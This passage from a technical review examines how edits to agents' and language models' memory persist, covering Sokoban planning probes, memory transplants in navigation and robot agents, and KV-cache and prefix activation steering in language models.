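The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs to get eight versions of each. The small standard deviations show that five separately trained probes give nearly the same result on these levels, but are a poor guide to how much the result would vary on new designs.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan after four steps of editing, and in their examples it followed the longer route. The edits partly explain this, because a probe will tend to report "never" on a square where the researchers have just added its own "never" vector. The unedited squares are more informative. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network itself produced any later part of that route in the decoded plan.

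### What the mixed schedule leaves untested

This experiment shows that the cell state influences the route over a whole episode. It can't show whether the new plan would persist if the edits stopped, because the "never" edit is still discouraging the short route at the last step. An episode would count as a success if the agent adopted the longer plan and kept it, but also if it was ready to return to the short one at every step until it was too far along for that to be worthwhile.

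As in the corridor, a fixed addition can build up in memory when the experimenter repeats it. How far it builds up here depends on the forget gate, f, which the network applies three times between steps. If f stays at 0.5, the total settles at about 1.14 times the original vector, and if f stays at 0.9, at about 3.7 times. These figures are only illustrations, because real gates vary from square to square and respond to the edit.

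The direction edit stops when the agent acts, so two agents under the same rule can receive different amounts of editing, with more going to the one that takes longer to act. In Hernán and Robins's terms for medical treatments, the "never" edit is a static strategy and the direction edit is a dynamic one.

Bush and colleagues varied the strength, α, and marked between zero and three squares of the longer route instead of always one. Success fell both when α was too low to change what the network represented and when it was so high that it pushed the activity outside its normal range. Marking extra squares improved success at low strengths but reduced it at high ones.

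The most useful variation for studying timing drops the "never" edit and keeps only the direction edit, which stops as soon as the agent or the box has passed the first square of the long route. The network then runs without interference, so this is close to a release test, although the researchers ran it for another reason. Success rates fell in both kinds of level, much more steeply for the agent's path than for the box's route. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares it represents as "never", and plans the box's route more by extending the directions already marked.

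The difference may also arise because a push is harder to undo than a step. An agent that steps onto the longer path can step back, losing two moves, but it can undo a push only if it can reach the other side of the box. By the time the direction edit stops, the board in a Box-Shortcut level may already favor the longer route. The success rates therefore do not distinguish between a plan that lasted in memory and a push that changed the puzzle.

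The same question arises in a third set of 200 levels, called Cutoff levels. These reuse the corridor layout, with a box that the agent must not push into the entrance, and the agent starts one square away from that box. Without edits or time to wait, it failed all 200. The researchers added a direction vector marking the agent's way into the corridor, a direction vector marking a push that takes the box clear of the entrance, or both. They repeated the edit at every tick until the box moved. With some versions of the edit, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed.

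Here a brief edit was enough to save the whole episode, and much of its lasting effect was in the state of the board. Once the box was out of the way, the agent had avoided the one mistake that could ruin the level, and it had several more moves to work out the rest. A few steps of waiting would have had the same effect. The results also depended on which layer was edited. At layer 2, marking the agent's path worked well, while marking the push did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the path. The researchers infer that layer 2, or the step from layer 2 to layer 3, is where the network detects that a planned push would block a planned path.

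### Stopping the edit on purpose

The earlier paper by Taufeeque and colleagues includes a more direct test. They trained similar probes, but on the cell state and the hidden state together, usually from all three layers at once. They also edited differently. When they simply added a fixed multiple of the probe's vector, the agent began to move at random. So they made the smallest change that would bring the probe's score up to a chosen level:

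h' = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the stored activity at a square, p is the probe's vector, h · p is the probe's current score, and α is now the target score, not a multiplier. If the target is 2 and the score is −1, the edit raises the score by 3. If the score is already 1.5 at the next step, the edit adds only 0.5, and if the score is above 2, the edit does nothing. The edit can therefore stay on for many steps and make no change in most of them.

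They tested these edits at many points sampled from the first 1,000 medium-difficulty validation levels. For the probe that predicts which way boxes will move, the average causal effect was 49.3% and the best-case effect was 82.5%. For the probe that predicts the agent's own movement, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The averages come from 24,000 data points and the best cases from 8,000, so there were probably three alternative edits per situation, and the best case used whichever worked best. An experimenter who wants one particular change should therefore expect an effect nearer the average. The gap between the two probes is large on both measures, which is consistent with Bush and colleagues' finding that direction vectors alone are much more effective at changing a box's route than the agent's.

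In a level with one box and two equally good paths, the unedited agent goes right for three steps, turns back, and takes the left path. When Taufeeque and colleagues marked the right-hand path in the agent's memory at the first step only, the agent followed it all the way. When they marked the left-hand path instead, the agent went left immediately.

The first of these two results provides evidence about memory that most one-time edits can't. If the edited agent makes the same first three moves as the unedited one, both agents then stand on the same square and see the same board, yet one turns back and the other carries on. Unless this difference comes from randomness in action selection, some effect of the edit must still be in the agent's memory three steps later.

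The other example is a nearly empty level in which the researchers marked an unnecessarily long route for the box. They repeated the edit at each of the first four steps, and the agent followed the route. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent worked out a shorter route from where it was and abandoned the long one.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that once the editing of a worse plan stops, the network usually forms a better plan and follows it. They give no rate, and the two cases they describe are small levels they built themselves. The finding still matters for interpreting the Shortcut experiments, where the edited plan was always the worse one. If Bush and colleagues' network behaves the same way, some of their successes depended on the "never" edit continuing.

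Bush and colleagues also removed a wall during some episodes, without editing any activity, to open up a shorter route for a box. In three of the five examples they show, the decoded plan switched to the new route, and in the other two it stayed with the old one. They conjecture that the network treats some plans as complete and stops searching for alternatives. When they instead added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed in all five examples shown. The agent therefore seems more likely to replace a plan when its route is blocked than when a better route opens up.

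### A plan written once

A later analysis of the weights in Taufeeque and colleagues' trained network helps explain why a worse plan sometimes lasts. According to the analysis, the network holds its plan in "path channels" in the hidden state. For example, a high value at a square in the "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The network builds routes by extending these values one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the stronger route eliminates the weaker.

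The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory at the start of an episode. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network completed both, kept the longer one and deleted the shorter. When the researchers left the longer route three squares from completion and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

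So the network kept whichever route connected strongly first, without comparing the two lengths. Normally that is the shorter route, because it takes fewer updates to fill in. Here the researchers wrote to memory only once, and the network then kept a plan nearly twice as long as necessary instead of the alternative.

This evidence comes from a single level, but it makes the release result look less like a general ability to correct bad plans. In the nearly empty level, the network could still build a rival route after four steps of editing, whereas in the level with two written routes, the rival already existed but did not prevail. Whether an edited plan lasts may depend on how complete it is when the editing stops, as well as on how good it is. Researchers could test this by stopping the same edit after one, two, three or more steps in many levels and recording how complete the stored route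 was each time.

### Clearing what the channels have stored

The hidden state has 96 channels across the three layers, and the researchers classified 59 of them as path channels. Clearing the stored values of all 59 made the network solve 57.6% (± 2.8) fewer medium-difficulty levels. Clearing the other 37 made it solve 10.5% (± 1.9) fewer.

Those two groups differ in size, so a fairer comparison uses 37 path channels picked at random. Clearing these reduced the solve rate by 41.3% (± 2.4), about four times as much as clearing the same number of other channels. The path channels therefore carry something the network needs from one step to the next.

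How much the cleared channels carry from one step to the next depends on when they are cleared. The description of the edit as a "single-step cache" suggests that it was applied at every step, so that the channels held only what one step's computation could supply. If so, the 57.6% measures how much the network gains from keeping its plan instead of starting again before every move. A single clearing in the middle of an episode would instead measure whether the network can rebuild a lost plan before it makes a serious mistake. It might do that quite well, because the whole board is visible.

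The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues keeps nothing in memory between steps. At the end of training it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, against 76.6% for the DRC. A probe could still read future pushes from its activity about as well as from the DRC's, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms) of 84.5%. But the ResNet computed its plan afresh at every step, so the plan did not improve over an episode, and a one-time edit to it would be gone by the next step.

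### One move or a whole level

In the same weight-level analysis, the researchers scored another set of edits by transition, meaning a single step from one board to the next. They picked a move at random, edited the channels to produce it, and checked whether the agent made it. Edits to the box-movement channels produced the intended move in 86.3% of transitions, and edits to the pooled next-action channels did so in 99.7%.

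The second figure is higher because these channels are almost the last stage before the move. The network copies planned pushes from the box-movement channels into channels for the agent's own movement, and picks the next move from those. It then spreads that move across the whole grid in the pooled next-action channels, one for each direction, and the final layers read the move from there. Setting the "up" channel high is therefore close to setting the agent's move to "up" directly.

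If the stored plan takes the agent left along a passage and an experimenter uses the pooled channels to make it go up for one step, the edit counts as a success. But the stored route to the left is unchanged, and at the next step the network can read its move from that route again or revise the route to allow for the new position. These channels are part of the carried hidden state, so the edit is a state write by location. In practice, it may behave more like the edit to the transient copy in the corridor if the network recomputes the channels from the plan before each move. The score of 99.7% cannot settle this because it does not measure the second move.

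An edit can also change the plan without changing the next move. Some path channels are short-term and hold pushes due within about ten steps, while long-term channels hold pushes from about ten to fifty steps ahead. If a box has to cross the same square twice, first going right and later going down, a long-term channel stores the second push while a short-term channel stores the first. After the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel. If an edit changed the second push at the start of the episode, a test based on the next move would probably count the edit as a failure, even if the box went the new way twenty steps later.

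A success rate for whole levels, such as Bush and colleagues' 98.8%, can't be converted into a success rate per move, or the reverse. If an agent needed 30 edited moves in a row, the median solution length in the main training levels, and each succeeded independently 86.3% of the time, all 30 would succeed in about 1.2% of attempts. At 99.7% per move, the figure would be about 91%. But in an Agent-Shortcut level, most of the moves don't need to change. The edit has to get the agent past one fork, after which the longer path may be the quickest way on. An edit that often failed on individual moves could therefore do very well on these levels if it succeeded at the fork. One bad push could also ruin a level even if the edit succeeded on nearly every move.

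For the same reason, the gap between the 49.3% from the earlier probe edits and the 80.6% from the Box-Shortcut levels does not show that the second method is better. The 49.3% is an average over situations sampled from standard benchmark levels, while the 80.6% counts finished levels, with edits made at every step, and the researchers designed those levels to have two clear routes.

Some edits are judged by their effect on the planned route rather than by the agent's moves or its results on levels. When a route runs into a wall, the network writes a negative value there, which spreads back along the route and erases it. The researchers reversed the sign of these negative values and checked whether the neighboring part of the route survived. It did in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. This tests how the network discards a route, so an edit could succeed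 without changing any of the agent's moves.

### Cell state or hidden state

The two groups place the plan in different parts of the memory. Bush and colleagues read and edited the cell state, c. The later analysis of Taufeeque and colleagues' network finds the plan mainly in the hidden state, q, and presents evidence that c matters much less. Setting the cell state in all three layers to its average at the first tick of every step reduced the solve rate by about 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state reduced the solve rate to zero. Fixing the forget gate at its average reduced it by less than 3%.

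These results are compatible because averaging the cell state tests whether the network needs what is stored there, while adding a vector to it tests whether the addition will change what the network does. The second equation of the update computes q from c at every tick, so a direction added to the cell state can reach the hidden state and influence later moves, even if the network would have worked without the old cell state. The researchers also note that the two states look very similar.

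The total failure after averaging the hidden state probably overstates how much of the plan the hidden state contains. Averaging changes every channel, including those that mark the targets, and the network starts every step from a combination of values that may never have occurred in training. Clearing only the path channels is a more specific test, and it did less damage.

The networks also differ. Both have three layers and three ticks, but Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic description of an eight-by-eight board, while Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about two billion steps on ten-by-ten color images whose outermost squares are always walls. The later analysis found similar path channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the general arrangement does not seem specific to one training run. But those networks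 all used that analysis's training setup, and the balance between c and q could be different in Bush and colleagues' network.

This affects how long an edit is likely to last. A one-time addition to c survives directly only to the extent that the forget gate preserves it, and the gate is applied three times per step. An addition to q can persist only through its effect on the gates and the new content at the next tick, where the network's planning computation can extend it along a route or suppress it. Writing the same route once into c and once into q of the same network, and counting the steps until each disappears, would show which kind of memory preserves an edited plan longer.

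## Replacing or erasing an agent's memory at one moment

The Sokoban edits changed part of a network's memory, and many of them lasted several steps. A simpler experiment is to overwrite the whole memory once and then let the agent continue without further edits. The new contents can come from another run (a transplant) or be a blank value (an erasure).

### One agent's memory in another agent

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses that were new to them. The agents knew their own position and heading and the goal's coordinates, but couldn't see walls. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, mostly by feeling their way along the walls. Their average efficiency was 62.9%. Efficiency in an episode is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of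 the agent's path, or zero if the agent fails.

When an agent reached the goal, the researchers copied its memory, the 3,072 numbers stored by a three-layer LSTM, into a second agent of the same design and placed that agent at the first agent's starting point. The second agent scored 85.0%, skipping the first agent's detours and sometimes cutting through space the first agent had never crossed. The memory was just as useful for the trip from the goal back to the start.

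The transplanted memory accounts for only part of the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%. Second agents that began with a blank memory scored about 72%, 13 points less than those with the transplant. Some of the rise from 62.9% to 72% comes from the choice of episodes. The second agent ran only on episodes where the first had succeeded, and leaving out the failures would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. Wijmans and colleagues also led an untrained network along the first agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory. That worked no better than a blank memory, so the useful content depends on what the first agent learned in training.

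The second agent had its own weights, which the researchers trained with transplanted memories as starting points. The experiment therefore shows that the memory holds enough information for a network trained to read it, which is closer to what a linear probe shows. Testing whether an agent uses its own memory requires putting the donor's memory into the same network without changing the weights.

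### A summary from another task

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, did this with agents trained on many tasks to adapt to a new one from experience, without any change to their weights. Each agent is a transformer that reads up to 32 recent steps directly and summarizes everything earlier in four tokens of 256 numbers each. When it has accumulated 32 steps, it combines them with the old summary to write a new one, then discards the steps. At that point the summary is the only history the network carries forward, so replacing it then replaces the agent's entire memory of earlier steps.

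In each of 256 test tasks, the researchers replaced the agent's summary at one boundary with the summary the same network had produced at that boundary in a different task (the donor). As a control, they cleared the summary once by resetting it to the value it has at the start of every task. They did this for three separately trained networks.

In the Key-to-Door task, the agent searches a dark eight-by-eight room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It has 500 steps to make repeated attempts in the same room, each lasting up to 50 moves. Once it has found the key, it should go straight to that location on later attempts. Just before step 257, Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with a donor's. On the next attempt, these agents visited the donor's key location first far more often than agents with their own summary or a cleared one. The effect outlasted later rewrites of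 the summary (the task had room for seven). Agents with a donor's summary also did worse than agents with a cleared one, opening fewer doors over the rest of the task.

In CountRecall, an agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must repeatedly report how many cards of one category have appeared so far. The unedited agent answers 98.9% of the questions correctly. After a transplant at question 64, the agent gave the donor's counts until the next rewrite, which came after question 96. Its answers then moved away from the donor's counts and partly toward the true ones.

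### Why the false key lasted longer than the false counts

The opposite result might seem more likely, because the real key is still in the room for the agent to find again, while CountRecall never shows the early cards a second time.

The difference probably lies in how each agent gets evidence that its memory is wrong. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to go to the right place to find that evidence, and the false memory leads it elsewhere. A wasted trip rules out one location but doesn't show where the key is, and the network then bases its next summary on the false one and a record of misdirected searching. In CountRecall, the agent's answers do not affect which cards or questions come next, and the reward after each answer shows whether it was right. Wang and colleagues point out that these rewards are the only new evidence about the early counts. By question 96, the agent has received 32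 of them since the transplant without having to search.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this account. When they changed the Key-to-Door room every 500 steps without editing the agent's memory, the agent opened a door in 34% of the later rooms. A version trained to reset its summary at every boundary opened one in 72%, although it could not then repeat its success. They suggest that information kept from the previous room may bias the search in the new one, but note that the experiment does not identify which information is responsible.

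CountRecall ends seven questions after its first rewrite, so the two durations are not directly comparable. The counts began to be corrected after one rewrite, while the effect on the search for the key lasted through several rewrites.

The lasting effect in Key-to-Door must also be mostly in the agent's memory. The agent, key and door start each attempt in the same places, so a wrong turn in one attempt does not affect their positions in the next. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent was still behind after its memory had recovered.

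### What an erasure leaves open

Like any ablation, an erasure that makes an agent do worse doesn't show which of the removed information mattered. The agent may also do worse because it has never had to act with a blank memory at that point in a task. When Wang and colleagues cleared the summary at every boundary, accuracy on CountRecall fell well below the 68.0% achieved by a network trained without a carried summary. The network trained with a summary had not learned the other network's fallback, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much information was lost. The same caution applies to clearing the path channels in Sokoban. An erasure can also look harmless if the agent can recover the lost information from its surroundings.

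A transplant can show what the memory contained, because it should cause a particular mistake. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran transplants and erasures on robot policies that store past observations. In their Put Back task, a simulated robot takes a block from a mat and later must return it to the same mat. By then all the candidate mats are empty, so the current image doesn't show which one is correct.

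The researchers replaced the robot's stored history at a preset event during ordinary episodes. To test whether the replacement procedure itself does damage, they rebuilt the robot's own history. This did almost no damage, as the policy BridgeVLA++ succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and the policy Mem-0 in 47 of 48. When they substituted a history in which the block came from a different mat, the policies each failed all 48 runs, and the robot went for that mat every time.

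In a separate group of Mem-0 runs, the robot succeeded in 5 of 24 runs when its history was cleared early and 6 of 24 when it was cleared later. Success rates alone would not distinguish a transplant from a more damaging erasure, but the robot's first sustained movement does. It was toward the donor's mat more often after a transplant than after a clearing, by 58 percentage points at the early event and 67 at the later one. General disruption would not produce that difference. The robot kept storing new observations after the clearing, so the comparison is with a robot that had lost its past but was still forming new memories.

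After the early transplants, the robot's next movements did not yet favor either mat, but in every run it later went to the mat its new memory indicated. So a fixed-state test at that point would have missed the effect.

Such a test can also make memory look more useful than it is. In another task, Swap, the robot must exchange two identical blocks using three trays. Zhang, Xiang and Chen tested the policy with two different histories at the same point, before it chose a tray. The robot's next movements differed in all 24 pairs, but it headed for the same tray with either history, even though it needed memory to choose the tray.

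### Keeping or randomizing part of the memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, transplanted memory that helps the agent, then damaged selected parts of that memory. Their agent moves through a ten-by-ten maze and sees only the three-by-three area around itself. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can shorten its route on later trips. Its hidden state eventually settles into a loop that repeats with each trip.

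The researchers took a hidden state from a settled loop and wrote it into the agent once, at the start of an episode. They repeated the experiment with parts of that state replaced by random values. They chose the parts using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with the shape and position of the agent's route. They measured how many steps the agent needed to settle on a good route.

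| Memory at the start | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 steps |
| Complete settled state | about 50 steps |
| Settled state, only the route-related directions kept | about 50 steps |
| Settled state, only the route-related directions randomized | about 250 steps |

The last two rows show that the injection still helped after most of the state was randomized, so the benefit did not depend on the whole state being one the network normally enters. They also show that randomizing a few directions removed more of the benefit than it would have if the useful information were spread evenly through the state.

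Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, had reported the same pattern, with the same peaks, in the same kind of maze. They typically selected five to ten directions from a hidden state of about 128 numbers, so the smaller edit did much more harm than the larger one. Because the two papers share an author and use nearly the same setup, their agreement is weak evidence that other agents would behave the same way.

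The injection makes the agent settle sooner, but an agent with a blank memory usually finds a good route too, about 200 steps later. This is how a system that is stable in Mooij and colleagues' sense would respond to a one-time write. Li and colleagues found further signs of stability when they added random noise to the hidden state of settled agents. In mazes and most of the video games they tried, the state soon returned to its earlier loop. The return took much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where moving enemies or prey keep changing what the agent sees.

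Stability may also explain why random values did less harm in the maze than a donor's summary did in Key-to-Door. Randomizing the route-related directions left the maze agent about as slow as a blank memory did, while the donor's summary made the Key-to-Door agent do worse than it did with a cleared memory. A coherent false memory can direct the agent's search and so affect the evidence it collects, whereas noise favors no particular destination and may soon fade.

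The injected state might help because it carries a general signal to stop exploring and follow a known route, as well as the route itself. Injecting a settled state from a different maze would distinguish these effects. If the agent tried to follow the other maze's route, the state would have supplied directions, but if it only explored less, the state would have supplied the general signal.

### Which part of the memory matters

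Transplanting an agent's whole memory moves everything in it at once. In Key-to-Door, the donor's summary may contain the locations of the key and the door, the areas already searched and much else. The agent's visit to the donor's key shows that something in the summary led it there, but not whether the network stores the key's location separately from the rest.

The partial edits in the maze narrow this down to a small set of activation directions. They were chosen because together they track the whole route, so they could combine the route's heading, its length and the position of the goal. The edits keep or randomize these directions as a group, so they do not separate the three variables.

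Restoring one component of an erased memory can similarly show that an agent needs that component without showing which information in it matters. Mem-0 stores a single 4,096-byte entry, called the anchor, alongside its 30 most recent observations. In 36 episodes of Swap, Zhang, Xiang and Chen erased the robot's memory, let it continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored all of the memory, only the anchor, or nothing. The robot succeeded in 6 episodes with nothing restored and 20 with the anchor restored, compared with 26 when its memory was left alone. Restoring everything also gave 20, as it had to, because the 30 recent observations had already refilled and only the anchor was still wrong. Both repairs fell six episodes short of the result with intact memory, probably because of what the robot did while its memory was wrong.

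A carefully chosen donor can isolate one variable even when the transplant replaces the whole memory. Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum use the same idea. For a fixed-state test of Put Back, Zhang, Xiang and Chen built pairs of histories that end in the same state but differ in which mat the block came from. They also sent the robot on one of two mirror-image detours, which were irrelevant to the task. The robot chose the correct mat 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other, so its choice depended on the block's origin and hardly at all on which of the two detours it remembered.

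The same approach would work in Key-to-Door. The donor's room would have the same start and door but a different key. Transplanting the donor's memory would then test whether this can redirect the search for the key without disturbing the trip to the door.

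## How an edit persists in a language model: stored tokens and generated text

The researchers who transplanted or erased an agent's memory changed it deliberately. Steering a language model also changes its memory, although the experimenter usually means to change only what the model is doing at the current token. This happens because a transformer computes the keys and values it stores from the activations that steering edits.

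### From one edited token to all the later ones

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to the output of layer 20 in a 32-layer model while it processes one token, and makes no further edits. Layers 1 to 20 have already computed their keys and values for this token, so those are normal. Layers 21 to 32 compute theirs from activity that the edit has changed. The program stores these keys and values in the cache, which now holds altered entries for this token in those layers.

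When the model processes the next token, layer 21 compares the new token's query with the altered key and takes in some of the altered value. This changes the layer's output, and therefore the new token's keys and values in layers 22 to 32, although nobody edited that token. Later tokens attend to the altered keys and values of both the edited token and the new one.

As long as the text stays the same, the edit never affects layers 1 to 20. An edit to the last layer's output stores nothing, because no later layer computes a key or value from it. It can only influence the choice of the next token, so it is an edit to a transient activation.

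The second way an edit can last is by changing which word the model writes. The program adds the new word to the input, and the model processes it from the first layer up, so the word affects keys and values in all 32 layers. The word also remains in the input if the program discards and recomputes the cache, which erases the cache entries that the edit altered.

A stored entry does not fade as a recurrent memory can, but its influence depends on how strongly later tokens attend to it. If a layer attended equally to every token, one edited token would supply 1% of what the layer reads in a text of 100 tokens and 0.1% in a text of 1,000. Real attention is uneven, and a model may keep attending to the same early token.

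### Writing to the cache directly

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the stored keys and values themselves. They let the model process the prompt normally, then change one token's entry in every layer:

K* = K + c_k S_k

V* = V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are steering vectors for the keys and values, and c_k and c_v set their strengths. The model then generates its answer without further edits.

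The researchers wanted to make small models reason step by step before answering. To build the vectors, they used pairs of prompts containing solved examples, one with the reasoning and one with only the answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences.

By the time the program has stored the last prompt token's key and value, the model has already used that token to predict the next one. The researchers therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. They edit the key and value stored for the token just before it, so the line break is the first token the edit affects.

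This single write affected whole responses. Llama-3.2-1B's average answer grew from 122 tokens to 291, compared with 162 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Accuracy changed less. When the models always chose the most probable token, cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by a few percentage points, and beat ordinary steering in 19.

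Belitsky and colleagues also built vectors from explanations written in particular styles and tested them on 20 questions. The vector for numbered steps produced that structure in 95% of responses, but the vector for bracketed premises and inferences produced its format in only 15%. Most responses with the second vector opened with a word or phrase in square brackets but lacked the logical steps, so the edit influenced the first words without determining the form of the rest.

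The researchers argue that cache steering keeps edits from compounding. When an experimenter steers every token, each change passes up through the layers and forward to later tokens, which then receive the same edit again. Cache steering changes the stored keys and values of past tokens. The model doesn't pass these through any more layers, so the experimenter can change them in every layer without one change feeding into another.

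This holds for the edited entry but not for the tokens that read it. When the next token reads an altered value in layer 5, its input to layer 6 changes, where it reads another altered value. The effect can still build up through the layers, and the new token stores altered keys and values. Cache steering removes only the repeated addition at each step.

The test of the method's sensitivity to strength covers one model and one benchmark. Varying the key strength from 0 to 0.4 made little difference. Accuracy peaked at a value strength of about 6. Above 8, it fell below 52%, lower than the model's 53.7% with no edit, so even a single write can evidently do harm if it is too strong.

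### Steering one token, five tokens or all of them

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use the usual steering methods but stop them early. Their Prefix Steering starts at the final token of the prompt. A one-token edit covers only that token, and a five-token edit also covers the first four tokens the model writes. They compare both with full steering, which continues until the response ends.

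They tested four models, Qwen3 at 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks. In three tasks, the steering was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment or be polite. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to give the final answer either in a box or in plain text. They steered in two ways, by adding a vector and by using COAST, a method that turns the activity to a set angle from the vector without changing the activity's length.

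Each test has two scores, control and capability. Control is how often the model shows the intended behavior. Capability is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, for the first three tasks, and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the answer formats.

Editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering while reducing accuracy less. In a closer study of refusals in OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short prefix gave slightly more control but lowered accuracy further. Using a stronger edit could partly compensate for editing fewer tokens. Under full steering, strengthening the edit made the model only slightly safer and reduced accuracy substantially.

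In some cases, however, full steering achieved more control. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one in OLMo 3 7B, with some loss of accuracy. Schedules that faded gradually and methods that adjusted the strength at each token sometimes controlled behavior better than a short prefix, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

The researchers chose a layer and strength on 50 tuning examples to get the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's capability score. This is fairer than comparing a one-time edit and a sustained edit at the same strength, because the usable strength depends heavily on the schedule. But for additive steering they tried only four strengths, each ten times the last, so the best strength for full steering could easily have fallen between two of them.

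Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already prefer to box mathematical answers, which would make an instruction to use a box easier to follow than an instruction to write plain text.

### An effect on the last line

The best evidence that a brief edit can have a late effect comes from experiments with answer formats. The researchers recorded activations at the final prompt token with and without a format instruction, then subtracted the average without the instruction from the average with it. Adding the resulting vector reproduces part of the instruction's effect on that token.

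The model then had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem. A response counted as a success only if it ended with a separate line stating the answer in the required form. On 400 test problems, edits to one or five tokens could influence that last line long after the edits had stopped.

Zhu and Zhu connect this to prompting, which also works through tokens stored near the start. Suppose an attention head gives an existing token a weight of 1 and an added prompt token a weight of 3, before rescaling the weights to sum to one. It reads a value of 2 from the existing token and 6 from the prompt token. Together the two tokens have a weight of 4 and a weighted average value of 5. An edit that gives the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 5 therefore produces the same output as adding the prompt token.

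Such an edit has been proved to exist for one head and one query, provided that some direction changes how well the token's key matches the query without changing the token's value. The edit may not be exact for a different query. For example, if a later token gives the two original tokens weights of 2 and 2, their average value is 4, but the edited token still supplies 5. The error is at most proportional to the new query's distance from the set of queries for which the edit is exact. The proof does not extend to a whole model generating text freely.

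### Trading duration for strength

The same analysis gives a rule for replacing a long, weak edit with a short, strong one. Suppose a sustained edit adds λr at every position in a set S, while a one-time edit adds βr at a single position j in that set. Zhu and Zhu propose the strength

β* = λ(Σ a_i) / a_j

where a_i is the weight that the head gives to position i before rescaling, and the sum runs over the positions in S.

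Suppose a sustained edit of strength λ = 0.1 covers the five positions in S, which have weights of 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 10. A one-time edit at the first position needs a strength of β* = 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25 to match it. If the positions outside S also have a combined weight of 10, the total weight is 20. The sustained edit then adds 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.05 of the vector's value to the head's output, and the one-time edit adds 0.25 × 4/20 = 0.05. At the second position, which has a weight of 1, the one-time edit would need a strength of 1.

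The rule assumes a fixed state: one query, the keys and values from before the edit, and unchanged attention weights. In practice, adding r changes a token's key as well as its value, and the changed key alters the token's attention weight. Suppose adding r once raises a token's attention score by 1. The sustained edit then multiplies each of its five weights by e^0.1, and the one-time edit multiplies its single weight by e^0.25. Their contributions become about 0.052 and 0.061, respectively. The rule's error provably shrinks toward zero as r's effect on the attention score does.

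The assumption also fails as the model generates text. If the next token's query gives the first position a weight of 1 instead of 4, β* becomes 0.7, but the experimenter has already made the edit at 0.25. Full steering also edits another position with every token, so the sum keeps changing.

Zhu and Zhu checked β* by comparing a one-token edit with a sustained edit over 128 positions in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They did not use it to set the strengths in their behavioral tests, because an edit that closely matches full steering may also reproduce its harm to accuracy.

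### Altered state or altered text

Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not show how the effect lasts after the editing stops. The edit may change a persistent internal state that guides the rest of the response, or it may change the first few words, which then guide the rest.

In one example, an edit to the final prompt token makes the model begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" and then refuse. The generated text alone could explain the refusal, since a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Edits that change the format of the final answer are harder to explain this way because a stretch of reasoning separates the edit from the last line. But the edited model might still mention the format early on, or write its solution in a style that leads to one kind of ending.

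Researchers could cross the runs, as Yao and colleagues did with world models, to test whether the text or the cache carries the edit's effect. They could take the text from an edited run, compute a new cache from it without the edit, and let the model continue. If the last line still has the wanted format, the text is enough to carry the effect. They could also keep the edited entry in the cache and force the model to follow the reasoning from an unedited run. If the format still appears, the cached entry is enough, and both could be true of the same edit.

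Shih and colleagues' puzzle experiment is a partial version of the second test, because the printed token stayed correct and only the stored activity could carry the false value to the model's next answer. Once the model had written that answer, the text also reflected the false value, so the later steps of their free rollouts do not separate the effect of the stored activity from that of the text.

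### Steering through a long conversation

A sustained edit alters more of the cache with every token, an effect called cache contamination. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes incoherent conversations to this effect. According to the summary of their account in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), each generated token adds steered activity to the cache, and later tokens attend to a growing set of altered entries. If a model writes 20 replies of 300 tokens each under the edit, the last reply can attend to up to 5,700 tokens from the earlier replies.

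This differs from the corridor agent's memory, where each repeated subtraction added to the previous ones. When an experimenter steers a transformer at one layer, earlier edits can affect the layers up to that point only by changing the text, so a new token reaches the edited layer with normal activity for that text. Above that layer, the token carries its own edit and also takes in the altered values of earlier tokens through attention. Because attention weights sum to one, the amount it takes in within a single layer levels off once most of the attention falls on altered entries, but the effect can still grow from one layer to the next.

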